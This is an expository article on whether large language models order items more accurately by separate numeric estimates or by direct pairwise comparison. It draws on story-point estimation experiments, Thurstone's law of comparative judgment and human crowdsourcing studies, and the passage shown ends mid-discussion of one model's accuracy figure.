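# Pairwise comparison and direct numeric estimation in large language models, and what the difference shows about internal magnitudes

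## Two ways of asking, and how their answers are scored on the same pairs

A large language model can order two items by size in two ways. It can give a number for each item separately, which determines the order, or it can take both items at once and pick the larger. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked four models about the effort that software tasks would take. The separate numbers ordered the tasks more accurately than the direct comparisons did, even though people often find comparing easier. Other experiments have found the reverse. The disagreement bears on whether a model holds some internal quantity for each item, and whether its comparisons use that quantity.

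### The two prompts

Software teams keep a backlog, a list of work still to do, and many give each item story points for the effort it will probably take. Story points have no unit, and a 5 in one project need not match a 5 in another. In examples from Shetty and colleagues, a request for a horizontal swimlane on a planning board has 13 points, and a bug report about a web address that fails to select the right issue has 3.

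To get a number for the swimlane request, the researchers show the model that item alone. The prompt tells the model it is an expert assistant for story point estimation, gives the item's text, and asks for a single field containing the story points. This is a pointwise prompt, and the number the model returns is its *numeric estimate*. The bug report gets its own pointwise prompt. A pairwise prompt opens the same way but gives both texts, as Item A and Item B, and asks, "Which issue has higher story points?" The model must output 1 for A or −1 for B, and that choice is its *comparative answer*.

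The same pair of prompts works for facts that anyone can look up. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models how many kilometers long a river is, and also which of two rivers is longer. They worded each comparison six ways, three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller, and ran each wording with the items in both orders, for twelve prompts per pair. Swapping the order controls for position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the prompt. A model that always named the first river would score exactly 50% over the two orders, but with only one order its score would depend on how often the longer river came first.

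### How a model arrives at either answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. At temperature 0, the setting Shetty and colleagues used, the program picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

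So both kinds of answer begin as probabilities, and the probabilities carry more information than the printed answer. For comparisons, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, take the probabilities of the two permitted answers and rescale them to add up to one:

p(A) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

Item A wins if p(A) is above 0.5. The equivalent for numeric answers is the probability-weighted score, which is the average of the possible answers, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model gives 60% to the answer 5 and 40% to the answer 8 for one backlog item, and 90% to 5 and 10% to 8 for another. At temperature 0 it prints 5 for both items, but the weighted scores are 6.2 and 5.3, which rank the first item higher.

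The model computes the probabilities in a series of steps called layers. For each position in the text, a layer takes a long list of numbers, combines it with information from earlier positions, and passes an updated list to the next layer. The list at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the next token. If a model has estimated the Danube's length before it outputs anything, that information must be somewhere in the hidden states.

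A *latent magnitude* is a graded quantity for an item, inside a model or a person's mind, that both kinds of answer could be based on. A model with such a quantity for each river could state it in response to a pointwise prompt and compare two of them in response to a pairwise one. But the design of language models doesn't guarantee that the quantity exists or that comparisons use it. A model could instead pick the more famous river and be right fairly often.

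### One yardstick for both

Numbers and choices are different sorts of thing, so a fair contest has to turn one into the other. Turning numbers into choices is easy. Write yᵢ for the true value of item i and eᵢ for the model's numeric estimate of it, and let sgn be the function that gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The true order of a pair is sgn(yᵢ − yⱼ), and the order implied by the estimates is sgn(eᵢ − eⱼ). If a model estimates 8 points for the swimlane and 5 for the bug, both numbers are wrong but the implied order is right. Three measures follow:

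- *Direct pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the model's comparative answers order correctly.
- *Derived pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs for which sgn(eᵢ − eⱼ) matches the true order.
- *Internal consistency* is the share of comparative answers that agree with sgn(eᵢ − eⱼ), whether or not either is correct.

Internal consistency has to be measured separately because the two accuracies do not determine it. If a model has a derived accuracy of 80%, a direct accuracy of 70%, and no ties, its direct comparisons could match the order of its own numbers on anywhere from 50% to 90% of pairs. Agreement is 90% when the two methods' mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 50%, no better than chance, when they never make mistakes on the same pair.

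Average error cannot be used to compare the two methods, because a comparative answer gives no number to measure error on. It is also a poor guide to ordering. For example, if three rivers are 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 kilometers long, a model that doubles every length has an average error of 100% but still gets all three pairs right. If it instead answers 1,100, 1,090 and 1,080, its average error is about 7%, but it gets all three pairs wrong. Lehmann and colleagues report average error in an appendix because it measures how close the numbers are to the true values, not how useful they would be for ranking.

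Correlation comes closer to pair accuracy, but the two can still disagree. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the estimates and the true values fall on a straight line. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that it can be high for noisy scores that follow a line and much lower for scores in perfect order along a curve. Spearman's correlation, which applies the same calculation to ranks, falls between Pearson's and pair accuracy. Even so, in the story-point experiment, the model with the highest Spearman correlation did not have the highest derived accuracy.

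A correlation over a mixed collection can also overstate how well a model compares answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, and telling those prompts apart doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one of them.

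Pair accuracy avoids these problems only if both methods are tested on the same pairs, because pairs differ greatly in difficulty. When Landesberg added pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, the share that GPT-5's scores ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, though the judge was the same. Deutsch and colleagues give a case where unequal test sets reversed a result. MaTESe, a program that scores translations, seemed to beat another program, Metric-X, by 0.281 to 0.270 on a rank correlation. But the correlation is undefined wherever a program gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so MaTESe's figure was computed from 773 sentences and Metric-X's from 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296. The same caution applies to *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which reports that comparing beats scoring but tested direct comparison on 823 pairs and scoring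 on 6,792.

Unusable answers raise the same issue. Lehmann and colleagues drop every sample in which the model failed to give a valid number or a valid choice, so that all three measures cover the same set. This removes few samples for most models, but for Llama3-8B it removes 11.4% on average and nearly half for one kind of item. Their rule for reading numbers probably also biases the comparison slightly. If a reply contains several plausible numbers, the program keeps the one closest to the true value. This will usually raise the derived accuracy, though a closer number can still put a pair in the wrong order.

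The "true order" of a pair is a matter of fact for river lengths, but for story points and text quality it rests on human judgments, which can also be either separate ratings or pairwise comparisons. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) converts experts' separate ratings of replies to hateful posts into pair labels, using the same rule it applies to the models' ratings. A reference made from separate ratings may favor a model when it also rates items separately.

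### What to do with ties

A *tie* is a pair whose two items receive the same numeric estimate. The estimates don't order a tied pair, so the scorer has to decide how to count it. For example, the estimates might order six of ten pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and tie on the other two.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Derived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Count as half | (6 + 1) / 10 | 70% |
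| Drop | 6 / 8 | 75% |

If the same model's direct accuracy were 68%, comparison would score higher under the first rule and lower under the other two. Researchers have used all three. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the yearly contest for programs that score machine translations counted ties as errors from 2010 to 2012, dropped them in 2013, gave them the equivalent of half credit from 2014 to 2016, and counted them as errors again from 2017 to 2020. *GenArena* (2026), a study of models as judges of generated images, counts ties as errors and gets an error rate of 41.7% for separate scores. The rate would be 30% if ties got half credit and 24% if they were dropped.

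Half credit for ties is the fairest of the three scoring rules when the pairwise prompt forces a choice, as the story-point prompt does. A model that cannot tell two items apart still has to pick one when it compares them, and it will be right about half the time, so its tied estimates should get the same credit. Counting ties as errors can lower the estimates' score substantially. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking MaTESe's ties at random, which adds no knowledge, raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dropping ties favors the estimates, because tied pairs tend to be close and therefore hard, and the comparisons are still scored on them. Landesberg reports the tie rate and gives accuracy both with ties dropped and with ties at half credit, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters.

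Shetty and colleagues don't state a rule for ties, but under their formula a tie gives a sign of 0, which matches neither 1 nor −1, so it counts as an error. If their program follows the formula, giving ties half credit could only raise their published derived accuracies.

All of this assumes that the two items differ. Shetty and colleagues ensured this by drawing only pairs with different story points. In the counterspeech data, the experts rated the two items equally in about half of the pairs that answer the same post, so a tie can be the right answer. Alali and colleagues therefore allow "Tie" as a third reply in the pairwise prompt and measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a model agrees with the experts only as often as expected by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

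### One comparison, or a ranking built from many

Two questions often get mixed up in this literature. One is whether a single comparative answer is more accurate than the order implied by two numeric estimates. The other is whether a ranking pooled from many comparative answers is better than one based on a single estimate per item.

Pooling needs a method for turning choices into scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a score sᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

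P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first item scores 1 higher and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This produces a single order even when the choices contradict each other, as when a language model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Numeric estimates cannot form such a circle, since any set of numbers already has an order.

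The Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to choices from any source. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge conversations, also fits it to scores given to each conversation separately. The conversation with the higher score counts as the winner, and equal scores give each side half a win. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses Bradley-Terry scores as the reference and compares models' numeric estimates with them by pair accuracy, Spearman correlation and average error.

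Ranking N items by comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls to the model, while estimating each item once takes N. Liusie and colleagues worked with sets of 16 summaries, so the full set of comparisons took 240 calls and the scores took 16. On coherence, FlanT5-3B's ranking from comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and its separate scores had a correlation of 0.15. The gap is large, but the ranking used 15 times as many answers. The comparisons were also based directly on the model's probabilities, while each score was a single random draw at temperature 1.

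Pooling accounts for less of the gap than the number of calls might suggest. Liusie and colleagues also measured how many pairs the rankings put in the right order. This was 68.0% with only two summaries in the set, where the ranking rested on one pair in its two orders, and 70.9% with all 16. Pooling cancels random mistakes, so a gain this small suggests that most of the mistakes were systematic, or that the human ratings were too noisy for any ranking to match them much better.

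The same model can do better with comparisons on one task and with separate scores on another. On 7,000 single pairs of chatbot answers, Landesberg found that GPT-5's comparisons were right 80.6% of the time and its separate scores 60.5%, counting ties as half right. When the task was to choose the best of four answers, using either six comparisons or four separate scores, the scores captured 79.8% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring over random choice, and the comparisons 68.6%. This test covered only 40 prompts, and GPT-5's scores had captured only 21.0% on the 5,000-prompt benchmark, so the size of the difference means little. But GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores also beat its comparisons at choosing the best of four, by 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts.

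Extra calls can help numeric estimation too. In a trial on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer instead of taking one, and the judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time rather than 48.4%. A test of a pooled ranking against single estimates should therefore give both methods the same number of calls. The story-point experiment comes close to this, although it doesn't pool anything. For a project with n backlog items, Shetty and colleagues drew n random pairs, so each method needed n calls.

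## Why people often compare more reliably than they rate

Shetty and colleagues' result was surprising because research on people mostly finds the opposite. Much of that research builds on a theory from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* describes how someone with a noisy sense of quality, weight or effort chooses between two items. With one addition, the theory also explains why the same person might rank the items less accurately by giving each a number.

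### Thurstone's law

Thurstone's examples include judging which of two handwriting specimens is better and lifting two cylinders to find the heavier. A person who judges the same two specimens repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

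Write S₁ and S₂ for the two typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and r for the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. The probability that the person chooses item 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below z. If item 1 really has more of the quantity, this is the probability of a correct choice. Thurstone wrote the equation the other way round, because the aim was to work out the distance between two items from how often people chose each one.

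In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the two spreads are equal and r is zero. If two specimens are 1 unit apart and each impression has a standard deviation of 1, the person picks the better one with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. At 2 units apart, the probability is 92%. The Bradley-Terry model uses a curve of nearly the same shape.

Outside Case V, how often people prefer one specimen to another depends on both the size of the gap between them and how much people's impressions fluctuate. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example in which people prefer specimen B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the second gap is one and a half times as wide as the first. The impressions of B and C fluctuate more, which offsets the wider gap.

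The correlation r between the two errors also affects accuracy. Someone in a generous mood will overvalue both specimens, and the shared error drops out of the comparison. With r = 0.5, the person in the 1-unit example is right 84% of the time instead of 76%. If a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, the errors are negatively correlated, and with r = −0.5 the figure falls to 72%. Thurstone thought it safe to assume that r is about zero for complex items such as handwriting, and expected the contrast effect to be stronger for simple ones such as weights and shades of gray.

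### How a rating adds noise

Thurstone's law covers only comparisons, but it is easy to extend to ratings. Suppose a person rates a specimen by converting the impression of the moment into a number. If the conversion were perfect, two ratings would order the pair correctly 76% of the time in the Case V example, as often as a comparison, since both depend on the same fluctuating impressions. Any noise in the conversion makes only the ratings less reliable. If that noise is as large as the noise in the impressions, the ratings order the pair correctly only 69% of the time.

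People differ in how they convert impressions into numbers. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2025), five software professionals gave story points to the same ten backlog items. One of them gave 13 points to four of the items, while another never went above 3. These two people's scores differed by 6.6 points on average, yet they agreed on the order of 18 of the 21 pairs of items that neither had scored as equal.

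A constant habit like this distorts comparisons between different people's ratings, but it can't change the order of one person's own ratings. If the habit drifts, that order can change. A teacher who gets stricter while grading a pile of essays may give an early essay a higher grade than a slightly better late one. Someone who compares the two essays side by side applies the same standard to both. Coarse scales also produce ties between items that the person could have told apart.

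### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers, whom they assigned at random to give numbers or to compare pairs. The workers had to

- estimate what fraction of a box a circle filled,
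- estimate people's ages from photographs,
- estimate distances between American cities,
- estimate the frequency of single piano notes,
- count misspelled words in paragraphs,
- rate how relevant images were to the search query "Internet", and
- rate advertising taglines for a product.

The researchers measured the accuracy of workers' direct pairwise comparisons against that of comparisons derived from each worker's answers to consecutive questions, giving half credit for ties. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

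A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the same seven tasks with some different figures. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
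| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
| Misspellings | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
| Image relevance | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |

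The two tables probably come from the same data, since so many of their figures match, and the later one looks like a correction. It weakens the case for comparison. The most striking 2014 result, a 29-point gap for city distances, shrinks to 3 points, and scoring does slightly better for taglines. The only large gaps left are for circle areas and piano notes. Both are perceptual tasks with units most people have no practice using. Many people can hear which of two notes is higher, for example, but few can estimate the frequency of either. For ages, which everyone is used to thinking of in years, the gap is only 4 points.

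Workers finished every task faster when comparing than when giving numbers, but they may also have given fewer answers. The times are for a whole task, and the comparing group saw the same questions arranged in pairs. If each photograph appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared ten ages gave five answers. Each comparison would then have taken about 6 seconds, only slightly less than the 7 seconds or so for each number.

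### When many noisy answers are pooled

The method with less error per answer may not give the better final estimate, because a score from 0 to 100 can separate many levels of quality, while a comparison has only two possible outcomes. Still, scores aren't always better just because the order can be worked out from them. Shah and colleagues point out that this would follow only if the two kinds of answer were equally noisy, and their experiments found that they weren't.

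In the extended version of Thurstone's model, let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in one score, and σ that of the noise in a comparison, measured on the difference between the two items. The difference between two scores has noise with standard deviation √2 σ_c, so comparing orders a single pair more reliably than scoring whenever σ is less than √2 σ_c.

Recovering the actual values of many items takes more, because each comparison carries less information. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues consider the error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case, with the same total number of answers for comparing and for scoring. They prove that comparing is better if

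b_u σ² < σ_c²

and that scoring is better if

b_ℓ σ² > σ_c²

The factors b_u and b_ℓ depend on the noise in the comparisons and on how widely the true values can range, but not on the number of items or answers. So if comparing is the better method for a small project with plenty of answers per item, it is also better for a large one. The noise in the comparisons has to be low enough to make up for the lost detail, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the noise in each comparison.

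The proofs don't establish where the threshold lies, though. With the constants from the 2014 paper, the equivalent of b_u is at least 80, so comparing is certain to be more accurate only if the standard deviation of its noise is less than about a ninth of that of the score noise. Scoring is certain to be more accurate only if the variance of the comparison noise is at least 5,000 times that of the score noise. Most real tasks probably fall between those limits, where the theory doesn't determine which method is better. Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few answers of each kind on questions with known answers and measuring the noise.

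They also pooled workers' answers on three of their tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons, averaged the scores, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave values closer to the truth for city distances (an average squared error of 0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For misspellings, scores were slightly closer (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is well within the variation between repetitions.

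Comparisons ordered the items more accurately than scores did in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For city distances, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores, which means that the averaged scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 table, in which individual workers' distance estimates ordered 80% of pairs correctly. A few wildly wrong numbers may have dominated the averages, in which case the result reflects the effect of averaging more than how people judge distance.

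### Political texts and software tasks

Political scientists have used the same approach to measure things like the negativity of a campaign advertisement. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding of Political Texts*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) had online workers compare texts two at a time and combined the choices with a statistical model. According to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, which reuses the data, the resulting scores were more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

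The data include 9,489 compared pairs for 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, so each advertisement appeared in about 20 comparisons. In another 6,489 pairs, workers compared 334 survey answers by how much fear or worry about immigration each expressed. The result is good evidence that many cheap comparisons can replace expert ratings. But the comparisons and ratings differed in number and came from different people, so the result doesn't show that one comparison is more accurate than two ratings by the same person.

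Khan's work on story points is closer to the experiment on language models, but most of it isn't about human judgment. The main experiments use small prediction models trained on 23,313 existing story-point estimates from 16 projects. The comparisons in the training data are simulated from those estimates rather than made by people. In the abstract of the first version, from July 2025, Khan inferred from Thurstone's law that comparing would be less of a burden for people. That inference doesn't hold, because the law describes which item people choose and doesn't cover effort.

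A later version adds two experiments with people. In the first, the five professionals gave story points to ten items and compared ten pairs of other items. Comparing took 30.8 seconds per answer on average and rating took 37.9, even though a comparison requires reading two texts. But two of the five were slower at comparing. Average confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, and the whole increase came from one person.

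The professionals' comparisons matched the original team's order 76% of the time, and their ratings 70%. The 70% leaves out pairs that a person rated equally, which were more than a quarter of the pairs. If ties get half credit, the published answers give 63% for ratings, so comparing looks better than Khan and colleagues reported. But the test was very small, and the ten pairs used for comparison may have been easier than the pairs formed from the rated items.

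In the second experiment, unlike the first, comparing was less reliable than rating. Six student teams judged items from their own course projects. Some members of each team gave story points, others compared pairs, and then each team discussed both together. Comparing was again slightly faster on average, and the students were more confident in it. But when students compared the same pairs independently, they agreed only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The order implied by their separate story points agreed 70% of the time. Khan and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly reliable, which overstates how reliable comparing was here.

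### Comparisons that mislead

Seeing two items together can also distort how people judge them. In one experiment from *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2013), Jørgensen had 69 professional developers read the specifications of two systems. The larger had taken more than 200 hours to build and the smaller less than 20, a difference of at least 180 hours. Developers asked how much less work the smaller system would be gave a median of 40 hours, while those asked how much more work the larger one would be gave a median of 80.

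Both groups judged the systems to be far more alike than they were, and asking the question in one direction produced answers twice as large as asking it in the other. The direction also affected their later estimates for the large system, which were 64 hours in the first group and 150 in the second.

These developers still knew which system was larger. When two systems were similar in size, though, the ranking could change with the order in which they were estimated. When 35 developers estimated such a pair one after the other, they tended to give the second system the higher number, by a median of 66 hours in one sequence and 70 in the other. When Jørgensen asked 34 other developers to express one system as a percentage of the other, the effect reversed. The system they were asked about came out smaller, at 78% of its reference in one group and 70% in the other. The evidence for this reversal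 is weaker (p = 0.07).

Jørgensen explains the first results with a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky. When people compare a target with a reference, they check the target's features against the reference and neglect features that only the reference has. People therefore judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Jørgensen suggests that the reversal occurs because people expect an answer below 100 when a question is about percentages.

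In *Relative estimates of software development effort*, Jørgensen and Escott (2022) randomly assigned 102 professional developers to estimate the same tasks either in story points, which are relative, or in hours. The story-point estimates were less accurate and took longer, even among developers with long experience of using them. However, the developers in all these experiments gave numbers, and none simply chose the larger task. The results show that a reference item can bias people, but not how well the same developers would have ordered the tasks by choosing between them.

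### What people are comparing

Shah and colleagues conclude from their error rates that people don't compare items by first scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. If people did, they would make as many mistakes when comparing as when rating. This is evidence against the idea that people compare the numbers they would have stated. But people might still compare latent magnitudes and lose accuracy only when they have to turn those magnitudes into numbers. The extended version of Thurstone's model works this way, and it also predicts fewer errors for comparisons.

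The success of Thurstone's model is not evidence that internal magnitudes exist. Thurstone called the psychological scale an artificial construct, and noted in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the argument works even if sensations have no magnitude, as long as they differ from each other.

Response times offer more direct evidence. Moyer and Landauer, in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (1967), asked people to pick the larger of two digits and found that they answered faster when the digits were further apart, which is known as the distance effect. For example, people pick 9 over 1 faster than they pick 2 over 1. The effect would be odd if people simply remembered the order of every pair, and if they counted up from one digit to the other, larger gaps would take longer.

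*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes two related findings about people and looks for the same pattern inside language models. When the difference between two numbers is fixed, people compare small numbers faster than large ones, so comparing 1 and 2 takes less time than comparing 8 and 9. People also answer faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller grows. Both findings fit a mental number line on a logarithmic scale, where the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. There, 1 and 2 are almost six times as far apart as 8 and 9.

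Digits are a special case, because people see the number itself. In *Comparing Objects in Memory* (1973), Moyer gave people the names of two animals and asked which was larger. People again answered faster when the animals differed more in size. Few people have learned the size of each animal as a number, so Moyer proposed that they compare something like remembered sizes, much as they would compare two objects in front of them.

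The distance effect is good evidence for a graded process, but that process doesn't have to use a magnitude for each item. Very large cities, for example, tend to have more famous landmarks and busier airports than small ones. Someone who compared cities using such clues would also find it easier to judge pairs that differ greatly in size, because more of the clues would favor the same city.

People can sometimes choose correctly with one clue. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer studied the recognition heuristic, which is to guess that if you recognize only one of two cities, it is the larger. They report that German students, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio, all correctly answered that San Diego was larger, while only about two thirds of American students did. In an experiment with German cities, American students who recognized only one of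 the two cities chose it about 90% of the time. Some of them may have known other things about that city, so the figure doesn't prove that the students relied on recognition alone.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also show that a person can be quite good at comparing cities by population while having no idea of the populations themselves. Suppose people who recognize only one of two cities pick that one and are right 80% of the time. When they recognize both, they use other knowledge and are right 60% of the time, and when they recognize neither, they guess. Someone who recognizes 50 out of 100 cities will then get about 68% of all pairs right. Someone who recognizes all 100 will get 60%, because they can no longer use recognition to choose between cities.

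Brown and Siegler, in *Metrics and Mappings* (1993), distinguish knowing how items rank from knowing what range of numbers is realistic. When they told people the true populations of some countries, the people's estimates for other countries became more accurate, but the order of those estimates hardly changed. Someone can therefore have a fairly good sense of which countries are larger and still give very inaccurate populations. Such a person might compare countries without needing population figures, using either an internal magnitude with no units or a collection of clues.

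## The story-point experiment

All four models that Shetty and colleagues tested did better with separate story-point estimates than with pairwise comparisons. This is unexpected, because someone who can tell which of two countries has more people without knowing either population should do better at comparing than at estimating. Story points seem to favor comparing even more, since they have no unit.

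### The tasks and the models

Many software teams set story points by planning poker. Each developer picks a number for a backlog item, everyone reveals their numbers, and the team discusses any disagreement until it agrees on a number. Teams often limit the choice to a series such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, so many items end up with the same number. An item's story points are the team's shared guess at the work it will need, not a measure of the work it turned out to need.

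Shetty and colleagues posted their study in March 2026 and later revised it under the title *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models*. They used the same data as Khan and colleagues. Other researchers had collected it from the issue tracker JIRA, and it covers 16 open-source projects. The smallest project, jirasoftware, has 352 items and the largest, datamanagement, has 4,667. Story points run from 1 to 8 in one project and from 1 to 100 in two others.

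The four models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The last two are small models built for speed and low cost. As of December 2026, all four are small or old, so the results may not hold for current models.

In the main test, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise prompt gave the project's scale or any examples, so a model had only the text of the items. The researchers capped replies at around 20 tokens, enough for an answer but not for reasoning before it. In each project, they tested both methods on as many random pairs as there were items.

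### Estimates beat comparisons in every project

The accuracies below are averages over the 16 projects. Guessing would score 50% on the comparisons.

| Model | Derived pairwise accuracy | Direct pairwise accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% | 63.1% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.8% | 60.6% | 5.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 64.9% | 58.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 58.7% | 55.6% | 3.1 |

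For all four models on all 16 projects, numeric estimates ordered more pairs correctly than pairwise comparisons did. The gap was widest for DeepSeek on the datamanagement project, where its estimates ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly and its comparisons 59.5%. It was narrowest for Gemini on the duracloud project, with 65.7% for estimates and 65.6% for comparisons.

Shetty and colleagues ran no statistical tests, citing limited time and budget, but their results allow a simple one. If neither method were better, each project would be equally likely to favor either, and the chance of all 16 favoring the estimates would be 1 in 65,536 for any one model. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the result. A small gap on a single project still means little. In clover, which has 384 items, a gap of 3 percentage points is about a dozen pairs.

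The estimates could be inaccurate and still put the items in a useful order. Gemini's estimates for datamanagement had a Pearson correlation of only 0.02 with the true story points, but a Spearman correlation of 0.46. A few very inaccurate estimates can cause such a gap. Averaged over the projects, Kimi's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the true values, compared with 0.31 for an earlier neural network that Khan's team had trained on 80% of each project's items.

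The jirasoftware project allows a rough comparison with people. Five professionals judged items from it in the first human experiment by Khan and colleagues, scoring 76% with comparisons and 70% with ratings (excluding ties). On the same project, GPT-5 nano scored 54.9% with comparisons and 71.1% with estimates, and DeepSeek scored 64.7% and 75.6%. The models' estimates were about as good as the professionals' ratings, but their comparisons were much worse than the professionals'. The professionals had easier material, though. Khan's team had picked short items that began with a phrase like "As a user", because people in a pilot study did better on those.

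### Comparisons as worked examples

Giving the models comparisons as examples helped more than asking them to make comparisons. In another test, Shetty and colleagues asked for a numeric estimate as before, but first showed the model five pairs of items from the same project and stated which item in each pair had more story points. The average Spearman correlation rose for all four models, although GPT-5 nano's rose only from 0.3540 to 0.3544. Gemini's rose the most, from 0.347 to 0.399.

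Five single items with their actual story points helped the other three models more than five comparisons did. Kimi's correlation, for instance, rose from 0.411 to 0.452 with numeric examples and to 0.440 with comparisons. Some of the benefit of the comparisons may have come from showing the models more of the project, since five pairs can contain ten different items. The researchers didn't test a prompt with the same ten items and no comparisons, which would have shown how much.

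### What the pairwise prompt may have missed

Shetty and colleagues conclude from the accuracies that comparing two items is not easier for language models than estimating each one. They also conclude that models "may internally rely on a latent numerical representation even when generating comparative decisions". They report neither a direct test of this second conclusion nor how often a model's comparisons agree with its own estimates.

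The first conclusion is sound for the prompts used, but several features of the pairwise prompt could have made the models look worse at comparing than they are. For example, the models saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random, so position bias could have pulled their accuracy towards 50%. If position alone determined Kimi's choice for 45% of the pairs, and its other choices were as accurate as its estimates, its accuracy on direct comparisons would be 58.2%, which matches the published figure. For Gemini, position would have to determine the choice for 35% of the pairs.

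A bias that strong would be a weakness in a single comparison. But it would also mean that the model could judge which task was larger, and that asking about each pair in both orders would recover much of the lost accuracy. A preference for replying 1 rather than the other permitted reply would have the same implications, and would have produced the same pattern because 1 always stood for Item A. The researchers used only one wording, so they could not separate these effects from poor judgment.

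The cap on reply length probably also hurt comparisons more than estimates, because a model has to assess two items before it writes its first token in a pairwise reply, but only one in a pointwise reply. With a longer reply, the model could estimate each item in turn and then compare the two numbers, which might close the gap entirely. Shetty and colleagues leave step-by-step reasoning to future work.

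The choice of data could also have favored the estimates. Open-source projects keep their backlogs public, so the models may have seen some of these items in training along with their story points. Having memorized an item's story points would directly help a model answer a pointwise prompt. But if the models had memorized many of them, the correlations would have been far higher than 0.4, so memorization can't explain much of the difference.

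### DeepSeek's figure looks too high

Kimi's estimates had a slightly higher Spearman correlation with the true values than DeepSeek's, yet DeepSeek's ordered 74.3% of pairs correctly and Kimi's only 64.9%. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how odd that is. If estimates and true values followed a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of r would imply

expected pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πr/6)) / π

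Real story points take only a few values, and the researchers left out tied pairs, which makes the remaining pairs somewhat easier. The formula can therefore be off by a few points.

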